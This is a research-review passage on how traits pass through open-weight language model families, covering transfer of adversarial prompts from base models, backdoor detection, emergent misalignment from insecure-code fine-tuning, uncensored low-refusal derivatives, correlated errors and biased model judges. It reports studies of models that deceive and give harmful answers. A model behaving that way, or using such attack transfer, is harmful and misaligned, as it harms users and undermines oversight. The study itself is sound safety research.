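Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses from their base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who found that adversarial prompts developed against a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models did. An attacker who knows which base model a service uses could therefore develop prompts on a public copy of that model, even if the service keeps its own weights private.

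The same paper cites 2026 work by Zhong and Raghunathan on detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Their method compares a derivative with its base and is less reliable without the base's weights. An accurate record of parentage can therefore help defenders as well as attackers.

These findings concern averages. Fine-tuning can remove a weakness or reverse other behaviour, so a flaw in the base model is a reason to test its derivatives but does not show that each is vulnerable. Repairing the base model does not fix existing derivatives, because each has its own copy of the weights or, if it is an adapter, usually depends on a particular version of them.

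### Measured and asserted inheritance

Câmara lists five things a model inherits: knowledge, the tokenizer, cultural associations, memorised text and the licence. The evidence for them differs considerably, though Câmara treats all five as settled.

Câmara measured only the tokenizer. He counted the tokens that seven tokenizers produce for the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The Hindi text takes 5.15 times as many tokens as the English with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, and 2.97 times as many with DeepSeek-V3's. A Hindi fine-tune of Qwen2.5 has the same disadvantage if its developer keeps the tokenizer. Zhang's experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B showed that developers can replace the tokenizer, but they then have to train the model further.

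On knowledge, Câmara relies on earlier studies suggesting that fine-tuning mostly teaches format and adds facts slowly. Gröger and colleagues' results support this for short fine-tuning on familiar tasks. They provide little evidence about continued pretraining, such as Llemma's training on hundreds of billions of further tokens. The cipher and lookup-table experiments also show that even a small adapter can store some new information.

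The claim about cultural associations has only indirect support. Itzhak and colleagues showed that the base model influences a model's overall pattern of cognitive biases, including in-group bias and stereotyping, but the fine-tuning dataset mattered more for some biases. They did not test opinions or cultural values. Testing those would require a similar experiment with base models pretrained on text from different countries, each fine-tuned on the same local datasets.

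There is better evidence that memorised text passes to derivatives. Wu and colleagues measured how much of the MATH-500 benchmark Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce. After reinforcement learning, the model's answers changed much less on MATH-500 than on new arithmetic problems, which suggests that it still drew on the same memorised text. In TRACE's tests, child models also kept most of their ancestors' improved fit to particular training examples. Neither study measured how much memorised text survives long retraining.

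Experiments on behaviour cannot test whether a derivative inherits its base model's licence, because the licence is a legal condition. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. This requirement still applies if a developer changes nearly everything about how the model behaves.

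## Traits that change between parent and child

Developers fine-tune a model to make it differ from its parent. Their published descriptions cover some of the differences, but others appear only in testing. Tests have shown that training on one narrow task can change a model's behavior on subjects the training never covered.

### Similarity between model descriptions

Every model on Hugging Face has a metadata record, a short structured text that can list its task, licence, languages and software. Laufer and colleagues treated this text as the model's DNA. They turned each record into a vector with one entry for each common term. Each entry is the number of times the term appears in the record, divided by the fraction of all records that contain the term, so rarer terms count for more. They measured the similarity of two models by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

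Researchers sampled pairs from every arrangement of two, three or four related fine-tunes. Relatives were much more alike than random pairs, and models of the same generation were usually more alike than models of different generations. Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

This last result means that the children of one parent tend to change in the same direction. Suppose that the parent's vector is p and that each child's vector is p + d + eᵢ, where d is a change common to all the children and eᵢ is a random change particular to child i. If the random changes are independent and have an average squared length of s², the average squared distances are:

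- parent to child: ‖d‖² + s²
- sibling to sibling: 2s²

With no common change, the squared distance between siblings is twice that between parent and child. Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only if the common change is larger than the individual ones (‖d‖² > s²).

Hugging Face's record-keeping may produce part of the change that siblings share. The site tags any fine-tune that has a recorded parent as a fine-tune of that parent, so siblings share a tag that a parent at the root of a family lacks. Unless the comparison excluded such tags, siblings would look alike even if their developers had made quite different models. Laufer and colleagues found the same general pattern in the model cards, but this evidence is only partly independent, because the same software generates many of those cards.

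### Drift in licences, tasks and languages

To measure change in a trait, Laufer and colleagues divide the number of values that parent and child share by the number of distinct values they have between them, and subtract the result from 1. If the parent lists English, French and Chinese and the child lists English, French and German, they share two languages out of four, so the change is 0.5. For a trait with a single value, such as the licence, the change is always 0 or 1.

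The declared licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances. There are more of these inheritances than recorded fine-tuning links, so they must include other kinds of derivative. The declared task changed in 23% of cases.

Most of these changes go in one direction. Laufer and colleagues looked for the order of the 20 most common licences that best fits the direction of the changes. The best order fits 132 of the 140 pairs of licences with a prevailing direction, and 84% of the individual changes. For tasks, the best order fits 95% of the changes. If the directions were random, the best order would fit only somewhat more than half of the changes.

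Licences tend to change from restrictive terms, such as those of Gemma and Llama, to permissive ones. Gemma's licence, for example, prohibits some uses, including generating sexually explicit content. When Gemma derivatives declare a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness, or default settings in the software that writes model cards, could produce the same pattern. Declaring a different licence does not release a derivative from its parent's terms.

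The languages that models list drift towards English from parent to child. Large base models tend to list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few. There is no comparable drift towards Chinese, even though more base models now come from China. A parent's model card is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's.

None of these figures measures how a model behaves. If a developer fine-tunes a multilingual model and lists only English, the child may still answer well in French. A shorter model card reflects the developer's effort and doesn't change the model. A change of task is more likely to involve a real change, for example when a developer turns a model that fills in missing words into a classifier. Even then, the task tag doesn't show how well the new model performs.

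### Founders of vision-language families

Gaining the ability to interpret images is a substantial change in a language model, and the model's task tag should reflect it. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses Laufer and colleagues' dataset to trace how vision-language models, which take images and produce text, arise in the recorded lineages. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their particular traits become common in it.

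Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generation models, only 50 (0.218%) had a vision-language tag. Of the 1,063 fine-tunes with such a tag, 1,005 (94.5%) had a parent that was already a vision-language model. The 50 conversions from text came in bursts, with ten in November 2024. Cebrian concludes that vision enters a family through a few founder models and then spreads among their descendants.

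Even the 0.218% conversion rate among fine-tunes may be too high. In the same data, 14 of 10,487 quantized copies of text models (0.133%) had a vision-language tag. Rounding a model's weights cannot enable it to interpret images, so these cases must come from wrong or inconsistent tags, or from wrong links. If the same error rate applied to fine-tunes, it would account for about 30 of the 50 conversions.

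Cebrian appears to overstate how much a few founders dominate vision-language fine-tuning. The paper lists the 15 parents with the most vision-language fine-tunes. Donut, a document-reading model from Naver, leads with 28.2%, and the top three together have 48.9%. The paper describes these as shares of all fine-tuning links between vision-language models, but the 15 shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the links from those 15 parents alone. The leading founders' shares would be smaller if the total included every parent in the data behind the list. That data must cover more models than the main text, which gives a total of 1,005 links, because one parent's 127 links and 8.59% share imply a total of about 1,478.

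About 60% of vision-language models had no recorded parent, and Cebrian counts them as new roots, though he acknowledges that missing records could inflate this number. The share is no higher than for Hugging Face as a whole, where Horwitz and colleagues put it at over 60%, so it is weak evidence that vision-language models are especially likely to be founders.

Some apparent founders have ancestors. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model that Llama3-V's developers copied, was built on Llama 3. The second model on Cebrian's list, a version of LLaVA, has "mistral-7b" in its name, which indicates that its language weights came from Mistral 7B. Developers often join a language model to an image encoder before they release anything, so the weights of text models pass into vision-language models without appearing in the fine-tuning record. The study's finding that other developers seldom repeat this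 step, and usually fine-tune a model that can already interpret images, is more secure.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers that contained insecure code. The resulting models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025) reports in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. Since the code in the educational case was still insecure, the apparent reason for writing it must have influenced what the models learned.

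The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20% on the original study's eight main questions, which its researchers had picked for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two copies of each open-weight model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and had both complete 240 neutral sentences. Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

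GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell by 3.06 and 4.42 points, and Qwen3-235B's by 1.02 and 1.21. Three more models, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed a significant effect with only one seed. Two children of the same parent can therefore differ in whether they become misaligned because they were trained with different seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples.

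The length of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became statistically significant. An early and a late copy from the same run could have nearly the same coding skill but behave very differently outside coding.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open-weight models across 13 training datasets, including insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and excluded test questions on the subject of the training. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

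Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 10% to 55% gives a shift of 0.5, because the increase is half the gap between 10% and 100%. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. Capability is the average change, in percentage points, on three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model before fine-tuning | Overall shift | Shift in deception | Change in capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
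| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

All the models had the same training data and settings, so the starting model makes a difference. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models hardly changed, so the bad answers were necessary for the effect.

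The extreme results have other possible explanations. Ministral lost some of its general ability, and a weaker model's mistakes can look like misbehaviour. Qwen3.8-27B processes most of its text through a mechanism that the adapters did not alter, so the training may have had less influence on it. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one seed, which is a serious limitation given how much results varied between seeds in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment.

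The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they were, with a correlation of 0.67, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. However, every model in the table is smaller than the 200 billion parameters above which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects. Training data explains some of the remaining difference. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models. Other datasets had much stronger effects.

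A model's brand is a poor predictor of misbehaviour. The Qwen models in the table range from 0.001 to 0.236. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI agents that emailed each other in a simulated market. Misalignment rates had a standard deviation of 10.04 percentage points among versions of the same brand, compared with 2.17 points between the brands' averages. Part of this gap arises because averages vary less than single models do. Versions of a brand may come from separate pretraining runs, so the result does not measure the influence of shared weights.

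### Derivatives that seldom refuse

Many developers deliberately change how a model behaves. Companies usually train their open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people publish versions that refuse much less. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 of these modified models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of them. About 89 new modified models appeared each month until late 2025, when the rate rose to about 338 after someone released a tool that automated the modification.

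Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the modified models and copies. The share based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and then stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability. The totals are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

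Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested how such models behave. He found 8,608 repositories by searching for terms associated with reduced refusals, then chose 20 modified models from the main families and five unmodified ones for comparison. Each received 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of them on average, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. (10a Labs gives 74.1% for the modified models, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.)

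The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the change from parent to child, because most of the 20 models were not compared with their own parents. The count of 8,608 may also be too high, since the search terms included "roleplay", which many developers use for models they did not modify to reduce refusals.

Compliance did not depend on model size. Modification raised it most for requests for harmful instructions, from almost zero to over 75%, and least for requests that involved bias. Modified versions of Llama were among the less compliant. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were nonsense or errors, so the changes had not broken the models, although Sokhansanj did not test their performance on ordinary tasks.

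Of the unmodified models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 39% of the requests, and the others complied with 18% or less. DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on R1's answers to improve its reasoning. Refusals can evidently differ between related models even when nobody has tried to remove them.

Fine-tuning can also change which subjects a model avoids. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed an automated search for topics a model refuses to discuss. On a model with published safety-training data, it found 31 of 36 known topics within 1,000 prompts. They then searched Llama-3.3-70B and two of its reasoning fine-tunes, one from DeepSeek and one from the search company Perplexity. Llama and the DeepSeek model avoided substantially different topics. Perplexity's model did not show the political censorship they were looking for, but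 a quantized copy gave refusals in line with Chinese Communist Party positions.

### New traits or existing behaviour

A trait can be new in a child because training taught the child something the parent could not do, or because training made one of the parent's rare behaviours common. The ability to interpret images is clearly of the first kind, because no prompt can make a text-only model interpret an image. Its developer has to add new weights and train them on images.

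Emergent misalignment looks more like the second kind. The insecure code contained no statements about harming people, so the content of the harmful answers must have come from earlier training. Domingues and colleagues describe several competing explanations for why narrow training brings that content out. According to one, the model can already imitate many kinds of author, and fine-tuning strengthens its tendency to imitate an ill-intentioned one.

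A simple calculation, which fine-tuning does not literally follow, shows how a narrow dataset could have a broad effect without teaching any new behaviour. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the author being malicious. A malicious author writes insecure code 90% of the time and an ordinary author 30% of the time, so each insecure example triples the odds that the author is malicious. After ten examples, the odds have risen from 1:999 to about 59:1. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both kinds of author would supply it and the odds would stay the same, which fits Betley and colleagues' control.

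Fine-tuned models differ in their mixtures of misbehaviour as well as in how badly they behave. Among pairs of models with the same score on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in the shift of at least one behaviour. Overall, the score explained about 60% of the variation in the eight shifts. If there were only one malicious author to strengthen, the mixtures would be similar, so fine-tuning must be able to strengthen several tendencies separately or add something new.

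One way to separate the two kinds of change is to try to produce the behaviour in the parent without further training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Afonin and colleagues, who put examples of bad advice in the prompt without changing the weights. With medical or security examples, 2 to 17% of the answers to other questions were misaligned, so those models could already behave that way. Examples of insecure code had no effect, but this is weaker evidence because a prompt holds far fewer examples than a training run.

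Testing the unmodified parent on ordinary questions cannot show that it lacks a behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. The parent could still have produced such answers very rarely, and training could have amplified that tendency, just as a model that fails every attempt in a pass@k test might succeed with more attempts.

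Another way to test whether a behaviour was already present in the parent is to make a change that contains no information about that behaviour. When Perplexity's model began to refuse political questions after quantization, rounding the weights cannot have added Chinese political positions. The refusals must have remained in the weights in some form, even though the full-precision model did not show them. They may have come from R1's answers rather than from Llama, so a behaviour can already be present in the immediate parent and still be new to the family.

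The models' activations also suggest continuity between parent and child. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. In the experiment on financial advice, the researchers found a direction associated with honesty in the original Llama's activations. Adding it to the misaligned child's activations reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The child evidently still used some of its parent's representation of honesty. This does not prove that the parent had the misbehaviour itself, since a model could learn a new behaviour and represent it with directions it already had.

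Whether a trait looks new can also depend on which ancestor a model is compared with. Companies train models to refuse after pretraining, so a derivative that stops refusing differs from its immediate parent but may have returned to the behaviour of the original base model. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly describe emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier safety training. In their tests, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with a higher initial score has more room to drop.

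They also ran their experiment on the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.1, before the training that turned it into an assistant. Insecure code lowered its alignment score by 1.34 and 2.29 points, about half as much as it lowered the assistant's, and only the 2.29-point drop was statistically significant. If the effect were purely erosion of the assistant training, the pretrained version's score should not have changed. Repeating the experiment with more seeds could show whether the change is real.

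## How many independent models the ecosystem contains

A survey of 1,000 models that all descend from one base model is closer to a single observation than to a thousand. If 900 of them share a behavior, most may have inherited it from the base model, so the result is weak evidence that the behavior is common among language models in general.

People who compare languages or species have the same difficulty, which scholars call Galton's problem. Languages can share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because one borrowed it from a neighbour. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, illustrates the problem with 1,182 languages. Treating each language as an independent case gives a correlation of 0.39 between the number of speakers and the number of distinct sounds. Separating the language families gives a correlation of 0.58 between families and −0.07 among languages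 of the same family. The overall pattern came from differences between families, and there are far fewer families than languages.

An AI model can inherit another model's weights or borrow from its outputs through distillation. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) warned early on that language models are not independent systems, partly because newer ones learn from text that older ones generated.

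### Two effective numbers

An effective number is the number of equally common, independent variants that would give the same result as the real population. It has two versions, one for concentration and one for correlation.

The effective number for concentration is 1/HHI, where HHI is the sum of the squared shares. It equals n when n models have equal shares, and is smaller when the shares are unequal. Cebrian uses this measure to track how many parents account for new vision-language fine-tunes. The result depends heavily on what we count as one variant. The shares in his list of 15 leading parents give an effective number of 7.8, which falls to 4.6 if we group the parents by brand, so that the four Qwen models count as one.

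Downloads are spread across many models. No model released in the year to August 2025 had more than 2.8% of the downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for those models is at most 0.028 and the effective number of models, 1/HHI, is at least 35. This number can overstate how many models are independent, because it counts two equally popular models as two even if they are near-copies of each other.

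The second effective number allows for resemblance. Suppose we measure a trait in n models, each with variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent models has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Universe of Universes* (2026) uses this formula for the effective size of a group of language models that vote on an answer. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a way to see why, by writing the error of model j as a shared part U plus a part of its own, ξⱼ:

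Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

Averaging over many models cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part untouched.

### A worked example

The values in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured these correlations for the ecosystem as a whole. Each row has 1,000 models, and any two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5.

| Population | Correlation between families | Effective number |
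| --- | --- | --- |
| One family of 1,000 | – | 2.0 |
| Five families of 200 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Five families of 200 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Five families of 200 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

In the first row, the 1,000 models count as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5), or about 2 independent models. In the second row, each family counts as 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.5), or 1.99 models, so five unrelated families count as about 10. Doubling the size of every family would barely change that total. Even a modest correlation between families removes most of the advantage of having five.

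The correlation ρ differs from trait to trait, so the ecosystem has no single effective number of independent models. Derivatives that keep their base model's tokenizer have a correlation of 1 on any trait that depends only on the tokenizer. Two fine-tunes of one base could be almost uncorrelated on loss aversion, which followed the fine-tuning data in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment.

Correlation can also be useful. If a researcher applies two training methods to the same base model, the difference between the results has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a higher correlation ρ makes the comparison less noisy. But the result may hold only for that base, as happened with random rewards and Qwen.

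### Shared mistakes

The most direct evidence on ρ comes from studies of whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covers 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

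| Leaderboard | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

In a regression on the Hugging Face pairs, coming from the same company raised agreement by an estimated 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. Pairs of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, 27 points above chance, so most of the resemblance was present even between models with no obvious connection. Agreement was higher when both models were more accurate.

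The regression has no variable for weight descent, so the 7.6 points for a shared architecture are only a rough guide to what inheritance adds. The standard errors are very small, but each model appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

In a third test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Just five or six firms choosing at random would leave about 20% of applicants without an interview. However, some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so some of the models' agreement may have been correct.

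Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models only across developers. They wanted to correct for accuracy, because two good models will agree often just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

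Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, κ = 0.42. The full measure uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 official models from developers into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On two benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it. The study excluded pairs from the same developer, so it does not estimate similarity within a family. The remaining pairs may still be related, because one company's official model may descend from another company's base model.

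Similar mistakes also make it harder to find an independent judge. In the same study, nine models marked the answers of 39 others without seeing the answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the marked model's accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different family may therefore not remove the bias.

### Follow-up studies from 2026

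Later studies found similar correlations on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At the average correlation of 0.771, the three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from a different study. Some of the shared error is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

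*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.827, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. At those lower values, the 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more correlated within model families than across them, but with so few models the test had little power to detect a difference. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's own average, so averaging them reduces random error but not the error that models share.

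Voting among models helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

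### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Multiple-choice questions limit what a model can say. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model and reported 25 models in detail. To measure how similar the answers were, they converted each one into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors.

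A model's answers to the same request were often very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 to a Qwen model and 0.81 to GPT-4o, so in this example similarity hardly depended on which company had made the other model. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' text as possible causes, but did not test either.

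Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities need a better comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which are almost certain to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess resemblance remains. Neither study includes a matched set of human answers, so the size of that excess relative to human answers is unknown.

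The dispute also covers how many ideas the models produced. An early version of *Artificial Hivemind* described the metaphors about time as "just two primary clusters", which the current text softens to two visible regions in a projection. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 750 new answers from 15 models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river, but that there were also many rarer comparisons. They calculated an effective number of ideas from the entropy of the shares, which gives rare ideas more weight than 1/HHI does. The result was 6.2 when they counted every comparison and 1.9 among answers that offered only one. Much of the difference arises because some models listed several metaphors.

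### Descent or convergence

These studies show that models resemble each other within and between families, but they mostly can't show whether the cause is shared ancestry, similar data or distillation. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) names distillation and model-written training data as a primary source of hidden dependence, citing earlier work.

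The task itself can also produce agreement. If one wrong option is more tempting than the rest, even unrelated models will tend to choose it. Kim and colleagues' chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, so comparing against them overstates how much of the agreement the models' histories must explain. The same objection applies to the 87% figure for Colombian law. Human test-takers would be a useful comparison, since their shared mistakes can't come from shared weights.

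A very high correlation is more informative. On Helm, a vision version of Llama 3.2 and a Llama 3.1 text model agreed on 97% of their shared errors, as expected given their common origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Tempting wrong answers could hardly explain a figure so far above the average. The two models may share weights or a training source, or one set of results may be mislabelled, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

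*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) separates ancestry from training data more directly. It compares the rates at which models failed a set of safety tests and reports average correlations of 0.984 for the most closely related pairs, 0.811 for other pairs with the same data recipe and 0.779 for pairs with different recipes. By this measure, ancestry added about five times as much correlation as a shared recipe did, but most of the correlation was present in pairs with neither.

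There is reasonable evidence that model families converge, and shared descent adds further similarity by an amount that depends on the task. This suggests that the third and fourth rows of the worked example are more realistic than the second.

### How phylogenetic regression could help

Biologists and linguists separate inherited resemblance from other kinds with phylogenetic regression. An ordinary regression explains a trait y by a set of predictors X:

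y = Xβ + e

It normally assumes that the errors e are independent. Phylogenetic regression assumes instead that relatives have correlated errors, with a covariance of σ²C, where the matrix C comes from the family tree. The estimate is then

β = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀC⁻¹y

Multiplying by C⁻¹ keeps a large group of close relatives from counting as many separate cases. One way to fill in C, which Jäger uses for languages, is to reduce the correlation by a constant factor for each unit of distance along the tree. If that factor is 0.8 per fine-tuning step, the correlation is 0.8 between parent and child, 0.64 between siblings, and 0.41 between first cousins, which are four steps apart.

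Suppose that 20 fine-tunes of a Qwen model were trained with reinforcement learning and often write code, while 20 fine-tunes of a Llama model were trained without it and don't often write code. An ordinary regression would count these as 40 cases supporting the idea that reinforcement learning makes models write code often, but a phylogenetic regression would count them as little more than one comparison between two base models. The evidence would be much stronger if each family contained some models trained with reinforcement learning and some trained without it, and those trained with it wrote code more often in both families.

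Biologists often estimate Pagel's λ to measure how closely a trait follows descent. *Is your phylogeny informative?* (2011) explains that λ shortens the tree's internal branches, which weakens the expected correlations between relatives. A value near 1 means that resemblance matches the tree, and a value near 0 means that the trait no longer shows common descent. Researchers could estimate λ for AI models before and after adding training data and methods as predictors. If λ fell sharply, those predictors would account for much of the resemblance that had looked inherited.

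Such methods can confirm a pattern as well as dismiss one. Jäger also studied 422 languages to see whether those that use grammatical prefixes also tend to have prepositions. The correlation was 0.79 when he treated the languages as independent. When he used a tree and allowed for families, the correlation between changes in the two features was still 0.35, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.62. The corresponding correlation between numbers of speakers and sounds was −0.04, with an interval that included zero.

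A trait may also be common for historical reasons that have little to do with how models usually change. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) discusses three possible reasons, from the linguist Elena Maslova, why a trait is common among languages. Languages may change towards the trait more often than away from it, languages with the trait may have produced more descendants, or an early ancestor may have had it by accident.

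A habit may be common among models because many of them inherited it from a popular ancestor, or because models generally tend to acquire it. Estimating how often models gain and lose the habit can help separate these reasons. Suppose that in each generation 10% of models without the habit gain it and 30% of those with it lose it. In the long run, 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, of models will have it. If 70% have it today, the likely reason is a popular ancestor.

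There appears to be no published phylogenetic regression of this kind for AI models. Yax and colleagues come closest, but they used distances between models to predict benchmark scores, not to control for ancestry. They also calculated those distances from the models' outputs, which can be similar because of either shared descent or convergence. Controlling for a tree built from outputs could therefore remove the effect under study. A tree based on weights or reliable records would avoid that problem.

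Even with such a tree, independent models are hard to count. Merged models have more than one parent, and distillation passes traits between branches, similar to the contact between languages that Jäger's models leave out. Links missing from the tree also make related models look independent.

The hardest obstacle is that every descendant inherits the effects of both its base model's pretraining run and the data used in it, so researchers cannot separate the two by studying more descendants. They would need several base models trained separately on the same data, like the Pythia and OLMo models in earlier experiments, and others trained the same way on different data.

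### Selection and the breeder's equation

Variation also matters for how a population can change. Selection works only if its members differ in ways they pass on, and breeders of plants and animals express this as

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. Suppose the derivatives of one base model average 60% on a test, and developers build only on a subset that averages 70%. The next generation would average 68% if heritability were 0.8 and 62% if it were 0.2.

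Fine-tuned models can closely resemble their parent in a trait without that trait being highly heritable. For example, Qwen fine-tunes that keep the original tokenizer all have the same one, so choosing among them can't improve it.

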